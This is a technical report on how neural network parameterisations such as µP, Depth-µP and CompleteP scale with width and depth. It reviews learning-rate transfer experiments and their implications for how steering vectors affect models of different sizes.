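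The 1/n rule for hidden layers assumes that updates and activations are fully aligned. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (Everett, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) treats the degree of alignment as a variable. With no alignment, the sum above would have size η√n, and Adam's learning rate for hidden layers would need to fall only as 1/√n. The degree of alignment in real training has to be measured. In the paper's more general framework, the standard and neural tangent parameterisations can also learn features if each layer has a suitable learning rate. Kalra and Barkeshli point out that µP also assumes that the width greatly exceeds the number of training steps and that the dataset stays the same size as the model grows, which are rarely true in practice. Experiments are needed to test whether the best learning rate still carries over from narrow models to wide ones.

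Published versions of µP can look inconsistent because the same network can be written in several equivalent ways. Multiplying a layer's result by a constant θ and dividing its initial weights by θ doesn't change what the layer computes. Training also stays the same if we divide the learning rate by θ² for gradient descent, or by θ for Adam. For example, output weights v_i of size 1/n are equivalent to weights a_i of size 1 with a fixed factor of 1/n in front of the sum.

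### The spectral condition

Yang and colleagues condense the separate rules for input, hidden and output weights into one. If a layer has n_in inputs and n_out outputs, both its weight matrix and each update to it should satisfy

‖W‖ = Θ(√(n_out/n_in)) and ‖ΔW‖ = Θ(√(n_out/n_in))

where ‖·‖ is the spectral norm. *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* (2026) gives an equivalent form that is easier to picture, in which the largest factor by which a layer can multiply the typical entry size is Θ(1). (Embeddings need a slight change, because a token enters the network as a list with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.) Yang and colleagues also prove that these are the largest norms that work. If the weights or the updates exceed them at any layer, training blows up as the width grows.

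The spectral norm is a suitable measure because an update from one example acts on only one direction, that of h, and multiplies the length of h by exactly its spectral norm. Real updates average over many examples, but they still act mainly on a few directions. In networks of width 300, Yang and colleagues measured the *stable rank* of the updates, which is roughly the number of directions that account for most of a matrix's effect. It stayed below 10 even for large batches, though it could have been as high as 300.

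This is why people sometimes say the weights of a wide network hardly move in training. In a hidden matrix of width n = 4,096, the initial weights have a typical size of 1/√n, or about 0.016. An update with the same spectral norm has entries of about 1/n, or 0.00024, which is 64 times smaller. But when each matrix multiplies h, the terms from the update add up while the terms from the random weights mostly cancel, so the update affects the activations as much as the original matrix does.

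The condition also applies to optimisers other than gradient descent and Adam. Muon, a recent optimiser for hidden layers, rescales each update to the spectral norm the condition requires, so *Extending μP* (2026) gives it a hidden-layer learning rate that doesn't depend on width.

For a perturbation δ that enters a layer with fixed weights, the spectral condition implies

‖Wδ‖ ≤ C √(n_out/n_in) ‖δ‖

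where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the width. In a hidden layer the typical entry size of δ can grow by at most a factor of C, and in the output layer a perturbation with entries of size ε can move f by at most Cε. Weights that obey the condition therefore prevent the worst possible perturbation of a given relative size from becoming worse as the model widens. The bound says much less about depth. For a random square matrix with variance 1/n, C is about 2, and over 32 layers the bound permits growth by a factor of 2³², or about four billion. Hardly any perturbation could come close to this, since it would have to meet the most sensitive direction of every layer in turn.

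### The kernel regime

Under the neural tangent rules, each hidden activation changes by only 1/√n, but the output still changes by Θ(1). The n activation changes align with the output weights, which have an effective size of 1/√n, so their contributions add up: n × 1/√n × 1/√n = 1. A very wide network can therefore fit its training data while its hidden activations barely change.

In this limit the output is a linear function of the weights w around their starting values w₀:

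f(w) = f(w₀) + ∇f(w₀)·(w − w₀)

A training step on example x′ then changes the output for example x by −ηg K(x, x′), where K(x, x′) is the dot product of the gradients ∇f(x) and ∇f(x′). The function K, called the *tangent kernel*, measures how similar two inputs are for the network. In the kernel regime, the random initial weights determine K and it stays fixed during training, so training never changes which inputs count as similar.

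*Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020), which introduced µP, studies a class of parameterisations in the infinite-width limit. It proves that every one that is stable and trains at all either learns features or is in the kernel regime, but not both. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the result to Adam and similar optimisers. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2023) note in *Tensor Programs VI* that the standard parameterisation is in the kernel regime if its learning rate falls as 1/n.

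In their work on the spectral condition, Yang and colleagues trained networks between 16 and 4,096 units wide to tell aeroplanes from cars in 200 small photographs. The relative change in the hidden activations was roughly the same at every width under µP, but fell as 1/√n with width n under the neural tangent rules.

In the kernel regime, a steering vector computed as the difference between two mean activations would be almost the same before and after training, and nearly all of its length would come from the random initial weights. The usual method for making steering vectors relies on training having organised the activations around recognisable behaviours, which requires feature learning.

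### Why curvature in the weights fades

Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, explain why such networks become linear in their weights. Their simplest example has one hidden layer and a single number x as its input:

f = (1/√n) Σ v_i φ(w_i x)

Each v_i is fixed at +1 or −1, and only the w_i change. The derivative with respect to w_i is (1/√n) v_i φ′(w_i x) x. The squares of these derivatives sum to an average over n terms, so the gradient's length is Θ(1) at any width.

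The second derivatives form a matrix called the *Hessian*, which measures curvature. Each w_i appears in only one term of the sum, so all entries off the diagonal are zero, and the diagonal entries are

(1/√n) v_i φ″(w_i x) x²

The spectral norm of a diagonal matrix is its largest entry in absolute value, which here is at most a constant times 1/√n. If training moves the weights by a total distance R, the curvature can change the output by at most about R²/√n, whereas the linear term can contribute R. For a fixed R, the curvature becomes negligible as the network widens.

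The gradient and the Hessian scale differently because the gradient's length combines the contributions of all n units, while the Hessian's norm depends only on the largest contribution. Liu and colleagues prove the same 1/√n rate, up to logarithmic factors, for deep networks, including ones with residual connections. The rate depends on the width of the narrowest hidden layer, so a narrow bottleneck generally destroys the linearity. Applying a non-linear function to the output generally does too. A language model's probabilities are a non-linear function of its scores, so the argument could establish linearity only for the scores.

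This result does not show that wide models respond linearly to steering. Liu and colleagues study changes to the weights, and their theorem covers changes of a fixed total length. A steering vector whose n entries each have size 1 has length √n. Putting R = √n into the bound gives n/√n = √n, which grows with width and so does not guarantee a linear response. A vector of fixed length might fit the theorem better, but its relative size would shrink as the model widens.

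### Random and aligned perturbations

The rules above give the size of a perturbation's effect directly. Let δ be a vector with entries of size 1, added to z just before the output weights. Under µP those weights have size 1/n. If the signs of δ have no relation to them, the output shifts by

√n × 1/n = 1/√n

If the signs match, it shifts by n × 1/n = 1. At width 4,096, the two shifts are 0.016 and 1. They would be about 1 and 64 with the standard parameterisation's initial output weights, so their ratio does not depend on the parameterisation.

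Most perturbations fall between these extremes. If the cosine of the angle between δ and the output weights is c, the output shifts by about c under µP. A perturbation with a cosine of 0.1 moves the output 1.6 times as far as a typical random one at width 256 and about six times as far at width 4,096, so weak alignment matters more in wider networks. Random vectors therefore become a weaker comparison for steering vectors as models widen.

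A perturbation δ that enters earlier also has to pass through hidden weights, which after training are the sum of a random initial part W₀ and a trained part. W₀ roughly preserves the typical entry size of any δ. The trained part is a sum of terms such as −ηg v hᵀ, where h is an activation from training, and each term turns δ into −ηg (h·δ) v. If δ is correlated with h, the dot product h·δ grows like n and the trained part contributes entries of size 1. If δ is random, the dot product grows like √n and the contribution has entries of size 1/√n. *Tensor Programs V* mentions the uncorrelated case only in a footnote, as one that seldom comes up in training, but it occurs when an experimenter adds random noise to a trained model.

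A steering vector is built from activations, so it probably overlaps with the activations from training and interacts with the trained part of the weights. Random noise of the same length interacts mainly with what remains of the initial weights. The theory therefore predicts that the two behave qualitatively differently, but not how much any particular vector overlaps with the training activations.

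A random n-by-n weight change with total length R has entries of size R/n, so it alters the next activations by only √n × R/n = R/√n. A gradient update of the same length, computed from a single example, would alter the next activations for that example by R at any width. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) found a similar effect when it perturbed trained networks by a fixed distance in random directions: the hidden activations of the original and perturbed networks grew more similar with width.

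Feature learning also aligns the activations themselves with the output weights. In their comparison on aeroplanes and cars, Yang and colleagues measured the final layer's response to its input as a fraction of the largest possible response. This fraction started at about 1/√n in every network. By the end of training, it had risen to Θ(1) under µP but was still about 1/√n under the neural tangent rules. Since the activations of a µP network come to lie substantially along the directions that its output weights respond to, differences between those activations plausibly do too.

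### Curvature in the activations after feature learning

The size of an aligned shift does not show whether doubling the perturbation doubles the effect. The following calculation is this report's own and does not come from a published source. It uses the last hidden layer of a µP network, with the factor of 1/n written separately:

f = (1/n) Σ a_i φ(z_i + δ_i)

The a_i and z_i have size 1. Let δ be as aligned as possible, so that δ_i is +ε where a_i is positive and −ε where it is negative, and let φ be tanh, whose slope is always positive. Expanding to second order gives a change in f of

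ε × (1/n) Σ |a_i| φ′(z_i) + (ε²/2) × (1/n) Σ a_i φ″(z_i)

All the terms in the first sum are positive, so the linear effect is Θ(ε). The second sum depends on how a and z are related. In an untrained network, a and z are independent, so the terms have unrelated signs and their sum has size √n. After division by n, the quadratic effect is only Θ(ε²/√n). This result resembles that of Liu and colleagues, but this one holds for a perturbation of length ε√n.

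Training removes the cancellation. One µP step adds −ηg φ(z_i) to a_i. This term has size 1 and depends on z_i, so the average of a_i φ″(z_i) is generally not zero after the step, and the quadratic effect becomes Θ(ε²) at every width.

To put numbers on this, suppose that the z_i and the initial a_i are independent standard Gaussian numbers and that training has added exactly tanh(z_i) to each a_i. Including the third-order term, the change in f is about

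- before training: 0.48ε ± 0.27ε²/√n − 0.05ε³
- after training: 0.54ε − 0.14ε² − 0.04ε³

The ± marks a term whose sign varies from network to network. Its coefficient is about 0.004 at width 4,096, so training makes the quadratic term roughly 30 times larger. For ε = 0.5, adding δ to the trained network raises f by 0.23 and subtracting it lowers f by 0.30. In the untrained network, both changes are about 0.24. The trained network's quadratic term is negative because we assumed that training had raised f for this input; if training had lowered f, the term would be positive. The cubic term doesn't shrink with width in either network, because tanh levels off at any width. Even an infinitely wide untrained network therefore responds linearly to an aligned perturbation only while ε is fairly small.

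The quadratic term contains δ_i², which is ε² whatever the sign of δ_i, so it is the same for a random perturbation as for an aligned one. The linear effect of a random perturbation, however, is only about 0.011ε at width 4,096. Once ε exceeds about 0.08, the quadratic term is larger than the linear one, and in this example the perturbation lowers f whether one adds or subtracts it. So random noise can have a consistent effect on a trained network's output even though its direction is random.

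This example has a single layer after the perturbation and a single training step before it. In a transformer, every later block adds its own curvature, and the width theory does not determine the constants. The calculation suggests checking for curvature by steering a model by +α and by −α and adding the two changes in the score. The linear parts cancel, so whatever remains comes from curvature.

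## Tests of the width theory in trained language models

The standard test of the width rules in real training is learning-rate transfer. Researchers train models of several widths, try a range of learning rates at each, and check whether the best rate stays the same after removing the prescribed factors of n. Transfer is only indirect evidence about perturbations, since the test measures the loss and not the activations.

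### The 2022 experiment

*Tensor Programs V* reported the best-known test, which tuned a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters, 32 blocks and a width of 4,096. The researchers made a smaller proxy model by cutting the width to 256, which left about 40 million parameters. They tried random combinations of hyperparameters on the proxy, then used µP to transfer the chosen values to the large model. The search used 7% as much compute as pretraining the large model.

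They compared the result with a re-run of the same-sized model using GPT-3's original settings, and with OpenAI's published figures for a model twice as large. In the table, LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and HellaSwag tests whether it can choose a sensible continuation. "Few-shot" means the prompt included worked examples.

| Measure | 6.7B with µP | 6.7B re-run | Original 13B |
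|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss (lower is better) | 1.98 | 2.03 | not reported |
| LAMBADA, no examples | 73.5% | 70.8% | 72.5% |
| LAMBADA, few-shot | 74.7% | 77.1% | 81.3% |
| HellaSwag, no examples | 72.0% | 66.7% | 70.9% |
| HellaSwag, few-shot | 72.4% | 66.4% | 71.3% |

Two differences between the runs confound the comparison. The re-run mistakenly used a different way of representing token positions. It also used 16-bit arithmetic, while the µP model used 32-bit because it kept diverging in 16-bit. Nobody tuned the 6.7-billion-parameter model directly, so the experiment shows that the copied settings were good, but not that they were the best for that width.

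A smaller experiment in the same paper, which used a translation model with 40 million parameters and a proxy a quarter as wide, is better evidence on that last point. With the same computing budget, the researchers could try 64 settings on the proxy or 5 on the full model. They repeated each search 25 times. The median translation score was 35.33 with settings from the proxy and 35.00 with direct tuning. When they copied settings from the proxy under the standard parameterisation, training diverged.

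### A proof for linear networks

Until recently, the case for transfer rested on experiments and heuristic arguments. Hayou (2026), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, gave the first proof, for a network without the function φ:

f(x) = vᵀ W_L ⋯ W₂ W₁ U x

Gradient descent trains the L hidden matrices on squared error, while U and v keep their starting values. The output after a training step is then a polynomial in the learning rate η, which makes the problem tractable. For a single training example with target y, the output after one µP step is approximately

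f ≈ ηLky, where k = ‖x‖²/d

and d is the number of entries in x. The terms in η² and higher powers shrink at least as fast as 1/√n. The error is therefore smallest when ηLk = 1, so the best learning rate is 1/(Lk) at any large width. With four hidden layers and k = 1, it is 0.25.

Under the standard parameterisation, the output weights start √n times larger and the term in η grows by a factor of n, so the best learning rate must fall towards zero as the width n grows. In Hayou's simulations, it fell roughly as 1/n.

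After the first step, the higher powers of η no longer vanish. Hayou proves that the best learning rate still converges to a non-zero constant after any fixed number of steps, provided that the limiting loss has a single lowest point. But the proof gives the speed of convergence only for the first step, where the best learning rate is within about 1/√n of its limit. The speed matters because an optimum that converged slowly would not help anyone tuning a narrow model.

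The proof doesn't cover attention, non-linear layers or Adam. Hayou trained ReLU networks with Adam on synthetic data and saw the same transfer, so the result probably isn't limited to linear networks, but it hasn't been proved for language models.

### Which parts of µP help

Kalra and Barkeshli asked which of µP's rules produce the benefit in practice. They studied transformers trained with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights at every step. They compared µP with a standard parameterisation whose learning rate falls as 1/n in every layer, and listed four differences. µP has a higher learning rate for the embeddings, a higher learning rate for the normalisation layers, smaller initial output weights, and attention scores divided by d instead of √d. They trained all 16 combinations of these choices at widths from 128 to 2,048, up to about a billion parameters.

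They judged each combination in three ways. The first was how accurately a simple formula predicted the loss from the width and the learning rate. The second was whether an error in the learning rate raises the loss more or less as the model widens. The third was how much higher the parameterisation's loss is at very large width than that of the best alternative.

The standard rules came close to µP on the last two measures, but the formula's error was about three times larger because training was unstable near the best learning rate. The standard rules give the embeddings a learning rate that shrinks with width, so it is 16 times smaller at width 2,048 than at width 128. Using a rate that doesn't shrink with width removed the instability and made the standard rules match µP on all three measures. Lowering the embeddings' learning rate in a µP model caused the same instability.

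The initial size of the output weights, by contrast, had a negligible effect. This is a problem for the theory, because the derivation of µP shrinks those weights to stop the output from growing like √n. Kalra and Barkeshli suggest that warm-up, the common practice of gradually raising the learning rate at the start of training, compensates for larger output weights. They point out that the derivation assumes full alignment between the output weights and the changes in the activations, which real training may not produce. They tested only one dataset and one depth, with one random seed per setting.

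Everett and colleagues had already found that the alignment assumption was too strict. They trained tens of thousands of 8-block transformers at 14 widths up to 16,384, the largest with 26.8 billion parameters. All four parameterisations they tried allowed transfer if each type of layer had its own learning-rate rule. The best results with Adam, better than µP's, came from standard initial weights and a learning rate that was constant for the embeddings and fell as 1/n elsewhere.

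They also measured alignment during training, on a scale where 0.5 means that weights and incoming activations are unrelated and 1 means that they are fully aligned. In 1.9-billion-parameter models trained with Adam, alignment started at 0.5 and never exceeded 0.8 in the feed-forward networks inside each block. In the output layer, it peaked above 0.9 under µP, but only between 0.7 and 0.8 under the standard parameterisation.

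These results contradict the argument in *Tensor Programs V* that µP should be the only parameterisation that permits transfer. They are much weaker evidence against the width theory itself, because the best-performing rules come from the same sums over n terms. The results support only some of the µP rules, namely that with Adam, hidden learning rates should fall as 1/n and embedding learning rates should not.

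### Weight decay and the later stages of training

*Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) argues that even the 1/n rule is right only at the start of training. µP assumes that an update is better aligned with the incoming activations than the existing weights are, by a factor that grows like √n. In the paper's measurements of Llama-style models, this factor quickly fell to about 1 at both small and large widths.

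They trace part of the problem to batch size. An update averages over a batch of B tokens. For any one token, its own contribution to the update is fully aligned with its activation. In a simplified case with random data, the contribution of each other token is weaker by a factor of √n, but B − 1 of them add up at the √B rate. Together they outweigh the token's own contribution by about

√(B/n)

For the 1,048,576-token batches in these experiments and a width of 2,048, this is about 23. The derivation of µP holds B fixed while n goes to infinity, so it does not cover this case. Real gradients are correlated at first, which may be why the assumption holds briefly.

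Once the alignment factor is 1, the activations and the weights change by the same relative amount, so the relative weight updates should be equal at every width. But µP makes them smaller in wider models. For a model 16 times as wide, µP divides the learning rate by 16, which makes the relative updates 4 times smaller.

Weight decay can undo this. At each step it multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength. Growth from updates and shrinkage from decay eventually balance, and the relative size of an update becomes proportional to √(ηλ). If λ rises by the same factor as η falls, this relative size is the same at every width. In models with up to a billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens, learning rates transferred well when λ rose in this way and poorly when it stayed fixed.

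On this account, µP's main benefit in long runs is to keep early updates small, like an extra warm-up. Kosson and colleagues tested the idea by dropping µP's learning-rate scaling and adding an exponential warm-up. Learning rates then transferred well, although high ones were slightly less stable. Extending the usual linear warm-up to half of the run did not work.

Kalra and Barkeshli's results limit this argument. Their most stable parameterisations transferred without weight decay, and weight decay could not fix the unstable ones. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* that removing weight decay changed the loss by at most 0.4%, but their test lasted only 2,000 steps, too few for the weights to reach the balance that Kosson and colleagues describe. None of these replies challenges the measurement of alignment, which matters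 more for perturbations because it concerns the activations directly.

### Fitted rules and matrix-based optimisers

Instead of deriving how the learning rate should change, a developer can measure the best rate at several sizes and fit a curve. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, did this with models of 550 million to 3 billion parameters and found that the best rate was proportional to

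N^(−0.22) × D^(−0.35)

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the model lowers the best rate by about 14%, and doubling the data lowers it by about 22%. µP in its original form has no rule for the second effect, since it keeps the length of training fixed as the model widens.

Zhou and colleagues then trained models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, once with the fitted rule and once with an extended version of µP. These were mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. The fitted rule gave better results at both sizes. After a final phase on higher-quality data, the smaller model scored 43.5% with the fitted rule and 42.2% with µP on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in English. On a Chinese counterpart, the scores were 42.8% and 40.6%, respectively.

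The width rules may not have caused the loss, because the µP version also included rules for weight decay and training length, and the researchers had to extrapolate from runs of about 200 billion tokens. Still, they found that separate learning rates for the embeddings and other parts gave almost no improvement over a single well-chosen rate, which is hard to reconcile with Kalra and Barkeshli's finding. The two groups used different architectures and ranges of width.

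Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that newer architectures already prevent some of the problems that µP was meant to solve. Their models normalise queries and keys before taking the dot product. With this step, attention scores did not blow up with width under standard rules. When they left it out of the calculation, the scores grew with width, as *Tensor Programs V* had found, so the theory had identified a real problem.

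The newer optimisers Shampoo, SOAP and Muon transform each layer's gradient as a whole matrix, whereas Adam rescales its entries one by one. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derived µP rules for these newer optimisers and tested the rules at widths from 128 to 4,096. The rules improved transfer for every optimiser, but the best learning rate still rose with width for some versions of Shampoo and for AdaMuon, a variant of Muon.

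The likely cause is the number of directions in which an update acts. The infinite-width theory assumes that this number stays fixed as the network widens, but these optimisers strengthen the weak directions of the gradient, so later in training it grows with width. An update spread evenly over 100 directions has a spectral norm 10 times smaller than an update in one direction with the same typical entry size. As a result, µP makes the updates of wide models too weak.

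Splitting each matrix into blocks of fixed size reduced the drift, as did setting the spectral norm of each update exactly instead of relying on its predicted growth rate. With µP, blocking where needed, and weight decay that shrinks as width grows, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo needed about 1.4 times less compute than AdamW to reach the same loss in models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With unscaled learning rates and weight decay, this advantage quickly disappeared as the models grew.

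### Can a narrow model forecast a wide one?

If networks of different widths learned nearly the same function and the same internal features, researchers could expect steering to have similar effects on narrow and wide models. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) partly supports this premise. Early in training, wide networks had the same loss curves and made the same predictions on individual test examples. On a simple image task, they agreed throughout training, and their internal representations were consistent too. On language modelling and harder image tasks, differences between widths grew as training went on.

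The differences had two sources. One was random variation from the initial weights. Its variance fell in proportion to 1/n, and averaging several networks could remove it. The other was a bias that made even an average of several narrow networks do worse than a single wide one. If responses to steering behave the same way, averaging over several small models would make a forecast less noisy but would not correct its bias.

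Successful learning-rate transfer does not close this gap. *Tensor Programs V* points out that a useful proxy must be wide enough that its best hyperparameters have stopped changing with width, but narrow enough that its function is still changing, because otherwise there would be no reason to train the large model. The best learning rate evidently converges at much smaller widths than the function does. Nobody knows whether the response to steering converges early, like the learning rate, or late, like the function.

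Seo and colleagues found an even clearer case of the learning rate transferring without stable activations, in hybrids of transformers and state-space models, which process text through a running summary instead of attention. With the original µP rules, the best learning rate stayed the same from width 256 to 2,048, although the learning rates tested were about a factor of three apart. Yet the same models failed the standard check of µP, which tests whether the size of the activations stays constant as width changes. A perturbation with a fixed entry size would therefore have a different relative size at each width.

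Two networks that agree on ordinary inputs can still respond differently to steering. Suppose one network outputs h₁ and the other outputs h₁ + 5h₂, where h₂ is zero for every ordinary input. Their predictions on those inputs are identical, but adding 1 to h₂ leaves the first output unchanged and raises the second by 5. A steering vector made from ordinary activations is less affected by this problem than a random one, but at high strength it can still push the activations well outside their usual range.

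None of the transfer experiments above added a vector to a trained model's activations, so they don't test the forecast. A direct test would be to train models at several widths under the same rules and compare how they respond to steering.

Few released model families suit such a test. Kosson and colleagues cite Cerebras-GPT, MiniCPM, Falcon-H1, Command A and work from the LLM360 project as openly described models that used variants of µP. They found only hints of µP in other models. Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4, configuration files for xAI's Grok-2 suggest µP, and OpenAI's GPT-4 report cites a µP paper. Falcon-H1 is a doubtful case because, according to Seo and colleagues, its developers tuned 35 separate multipliers for stability and performance, not for transfer across sizes.

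Llama 2, which Panickssery and colleagues steered, is not on the list, and GPT-2 came out a year before µP. In either family, the larger models may differ from the smaller ones in how far training moved their hidden activations, as well as in width.

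## How residual networks change as layers are added

Developers usually make a language model deeper when they make it wider. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, note that many modern models keep the width at about 100 times the number of layers, so a model twice as wide is also twice as deep. The width rules do not cover this added depth. Bordelon, Noci and colleagues (2023), in *Depthwise Hyperparameter Transfer in Residual Networks*, trained residual image networks under µP and found that the best learning rate carried over between widths but not between depths.

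### How much a perturbation grows over L blocks

The usual remedy is a branch multiplier that depends on the depth:

h_(l+1) = h_l + L^(−a) F_l(h_l)

The factor L^(−a) is the branch multiplier, and a is the depth exponent. An ordinary transformer has a = 0. With L = 64 blocks, the multiplier is 1/8 for a = 1/2 and 1/64 for a = 1.

A small perturbation δ leaves the block as δ + L^(−a) J_l δ, where J_l is the Jacobian of the branch. Suppose that the branch has unit gain, so that J_l δ is as long as δ, and let c be the cosine of the angle between the two. Squaring the sum gives

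‖δ_(l+1)‖² = (1 + 2cL^(−a) + L^(−2a)) ‖δ_l‖²

If the branches are random and independent, J_l δ points in a direction unrelated to δ. In a wide network c is then close to zero and the middle term disappears. Over L blocks the squared length grows by

(1 + L^(−2a))^L

The bracket plays the same role as χ in the fully connected network, but it depends on the depth. At a = 0 the result is 2^L, which grows exponentially with depth. At a = 1/2 it is (1 + 1/L)^L, which tends to e, or about 2.7. At a = 1 it is roughly 1 + 1/L, which tends to 1.

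Now suppose that all the branches stretch the same direction and that δ lies along it. Then c = 1, the bracket becomes (1 + L^(−a))², and the length itself grows by

(1 + L^(−a))^L

At a = 1, this tends to e as L increases. At a = 1/2, it is approximately e^(√L − 1/2), which grows without bound. The table shows the growth in length, not squared length, over 64 blocks. Its middle case is weakly aligned.

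| Depth exponent | Unrelated responses (c = 0) | Weakly aligned (c = 0.125) | Fully aligned (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | 4.3 billion | 190 billion | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| a = 1/2 | 1.6 | 4.3 | 1,900 |
| a = 1 | 1.01 | 1.14 | 2.7 |

The activation may grow too. If it does, a random perturbation keeps its relative size, as in the fully connected ReLU network without biases, because at a = 1/2 both grow by a factor of 1.6. A fully aligned perturbation would become about 1,100 times larger relative to the activation, unless the activation lay along the same direction.

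For a = 1/2, the calculation also supports comparing steering in two models at the same relative depth. A random perturbation added a fraction τ of the way up passes through (1 − τ)L more blocks, so its squared length grows by a factor of about e^(1−τ), whatever L is. If it is added halfway up, its length grows by about 28%. With a = 0, the growth would depend on the number of remaining blocks.

### Which assumption fits a trained network

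Yang and colleagues discuss the fully aligned case in *Tensor Programs VI*. If every block had the same weight matrix W, the final activation would be

(I + L^(−a) W)^L h_0

where I is the identity matrix. This would probably explode at a = 1/2, which seems to be an argument for a = 1. Their reply is that training doesn't produce such a network. The blocks start with independent random weights, and a learning rate that falls with depth keeps the trained part of each matrix smaller than the random part by a factor of about √L.

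The formula with c shows why that is enough. If the trained part is smaller by a factor of √L, it can align a branch's response with the perturbation by at most c = k/√L, for some constant k. At that limit, the perturbation's squared length grows by a factor of about e^(2k+1) at any large depth. For k = 1, its length grows by a factor of about 4.5. If c instead stayed at 0.125 while the depth rose from 64 blocks to 1,024, the growth factor for length would rise from 4.3 to about 88.

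So for a network trained in this way, the random assumption is the better starting point, especially for a perturbation that is itself random, though it is not exact because the updates to different blocks are strongly correlated. The fully aligned assumption is more useful as an upper limit for branches of unit gain. Real blocks differ, and some may partly cancel a perturbation instead of reinforcing it. If c were −0.125 in every block, a perturbation would shrink to 60% of its original length over 64 blocks at a = 1/2.

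A steering vector probably falls between the two assumptions, since it likely overlaps with the training activations more than random noise does. Unit gain is also a simplification, since a trained branch may amplify some directions and ignore others.

### Depth-µP and feature diversity

Yang and colleagues derive their depth rule by working out what happens for every combination of two exponents. The branch multiplier is proportional to L^(−a) and each weight update to L^(−b). Two sums restrict the choice:

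- At the start of training, the L branch outputs are unrelated. They add up to about √L × L^(−a), so a must be at least 1/2.
- During training, the effects of the L updates are correlated. They add up to about L × L^(−a) × L^(−b), so a + b must equal 1. If a + b is smaller, the activations blow up as layers are added, and if it is larger, training has no effect in a very deep network.

Any a from 1/2 to 1 passes both tests. Above 1, b would be negative, and the updates inside the branches would grow without bound. *Depth-µP* uses a = b = 1/2. With Adam, its learning rate falls as 1/√L. With plain gradient descent, the learning rate stays constant because the gradient already contains the branch multiplier.

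Yang and colleagues pick out a = 1/2 with a further criterion, *feature diversity*, which measures how much the activations differ between nearby layers. If two points in the residual stream are a small fraction ε of the total depth apart, the difference between their activations is proportional to √ε at a = 1/2, as in a random walk. For larger a, it is proportional to ε, as along a smooth curve. For points 1% of the depth apart, √ε is 0.1 and ε is 0.01.

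When a is above 1/2, neighbouring blocks learn almost the same thing. The total contribution of the random starting weights, √L × L^(−a), vanishes as the network deepens, so it no longer makes the blocks differ, and neighbouring blocks also receive almost the same gradients. Yang and colleagues call such a network redundant and regard it as a waste of parameters.

Experiments on CIFAR10 suggest that diversity among the updates of different blocks matters in practice. One design applied ReLU before the weights in each branch, which made the updates of neighbouring blocks similar. The best learning rate still transferred across depth, but going beyond 8 layers brought no improvement. Another design replaced ReLU with the absolute value, whose slope is equally likely to be +1 or −1 at the start of training. These signs made the updates of different blocks unrelated, and training improved markedly.

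For networks with one weight matrix per branch, the transfer tests also support a = 1/2. Yang and colleagues trained networks of width 256 with between 8 and 1,024 blocks. Under Depth-µP, the best learning rate settled near 0.001 from 64 blocks onwards. The best rate moved considerably when they left out the learning-rate rule, when they used no depth rule, and when they set a = 1 and b = 0.

Bordelon and colleagues also combined µP with a multiplier of 1/√L. Learning rates then transferred across width and depth in convolutional networks and in Vision Transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The Vision Transformer results are weak evidence for this multiplier, because learning rates also transferred without it, but the multiplier did make improvement with depth steadier.

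They also measured how quickly a network's output approaches its limit as the network grows. Since an infinite network can't be trained, they approximated the limit with the average output of several networks with width 512 and 128 layers. After 250 training steps, the error of wide networks fell roughly as 1/L, where L is the number of layers, so doubling the depth roughly halved the error. In narrow networks, the small width kept the error high, and extra layers did not reduce it much. The results are encouraging for using shallow networks to predict how deep ones behave, but the test covered only ordinary images early in training.

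### What goes wrong with two matrices in a branch

The theory behind Depth-µP assumes one weight matrix per branch. Transformers have more: the small feed-forward network in each block has two, and attention has separate matrices for queries, keys, values and output. Yang and colleagues recognised the difficulty. If a branch computes W₂W₁h, a training step changes the product by

ΔW₂ W₁ + W₂ ΔW₁ + ΔW₂ ΔW₁

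Under Depth-µP, each ΔW is smaller than the starting weights by a factor of √L. The last term is therefore smaller than the other two by the same factor and vanishes in a very deep network. The whole network still learns features, but inside each branch the two updates add together instead of multiplying each other.

In experiments by Yang and colleagues, doubling the learning rate in a network with two blocks had about the same effect as quadrupling the branch multiplier, because both updates doubled and the effect depended on their product. With 1,024 blocks, doubling the learning rate was equivalent to doubling the multiplier. Rescaling the two settings can move the best combination, but it cannot turn one of these relationships into the other. The team concluded that no rescaling rule could transfer settings reliably across depth in transformers.

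Yang and colleagues also trained transformers of different depths on about 4 billion tokens of web text. At the end of training, the best learning rate fell with depth L roughly as 1/√L, as Depth-µP requires. In the middle of training, it hardly depended on depth, and deeper models were at first worse than shallow ones. They thought the rule might be useful in practice but would probably be brittle, since even the length of training could change how the best learning rate scales with depth.

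### CompleteP and complete feature learning

Dey and colleagues disagree that transfer across depth is impossible and recommend a = 1. Their argument starts from the same product of updates. For general a, stable training requires each ΔW to have size L^(a−1). After multiplication by L^(−a), the contributions to the residual stream are

- ΔW₂ W₁ and W₂ ΔW₁: L^(−a) × L^(a−1) = 1/L
- ΔW₂ ΔW₁: L^(−a) × L^(2a−2) = L^(a−2)

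Leaving aside constants, the ratio of the product term to each of the other two terms is L^(a−1), where L is the number of blocks. At a = 1/2 and 64 blocks, the product term is an eighth the size of the others. The three terms keep the same proportions at every depth only when a = 1.

Dey and colleagues call a layer *lazy* if its change during training comes to match that of a linear approximation in the weights. They require *complete feature learning*, which means that no layer becomes lazy with respect to any of the weights before it. Only a = 1 meets this requirement, so they named that rule *CompleteP*. They expect a shallow model's best settings to depend on both the linear and the non-linear effects of training, so those settings should not transfer to deeper models under a rule that makes the non-linear effects fade.

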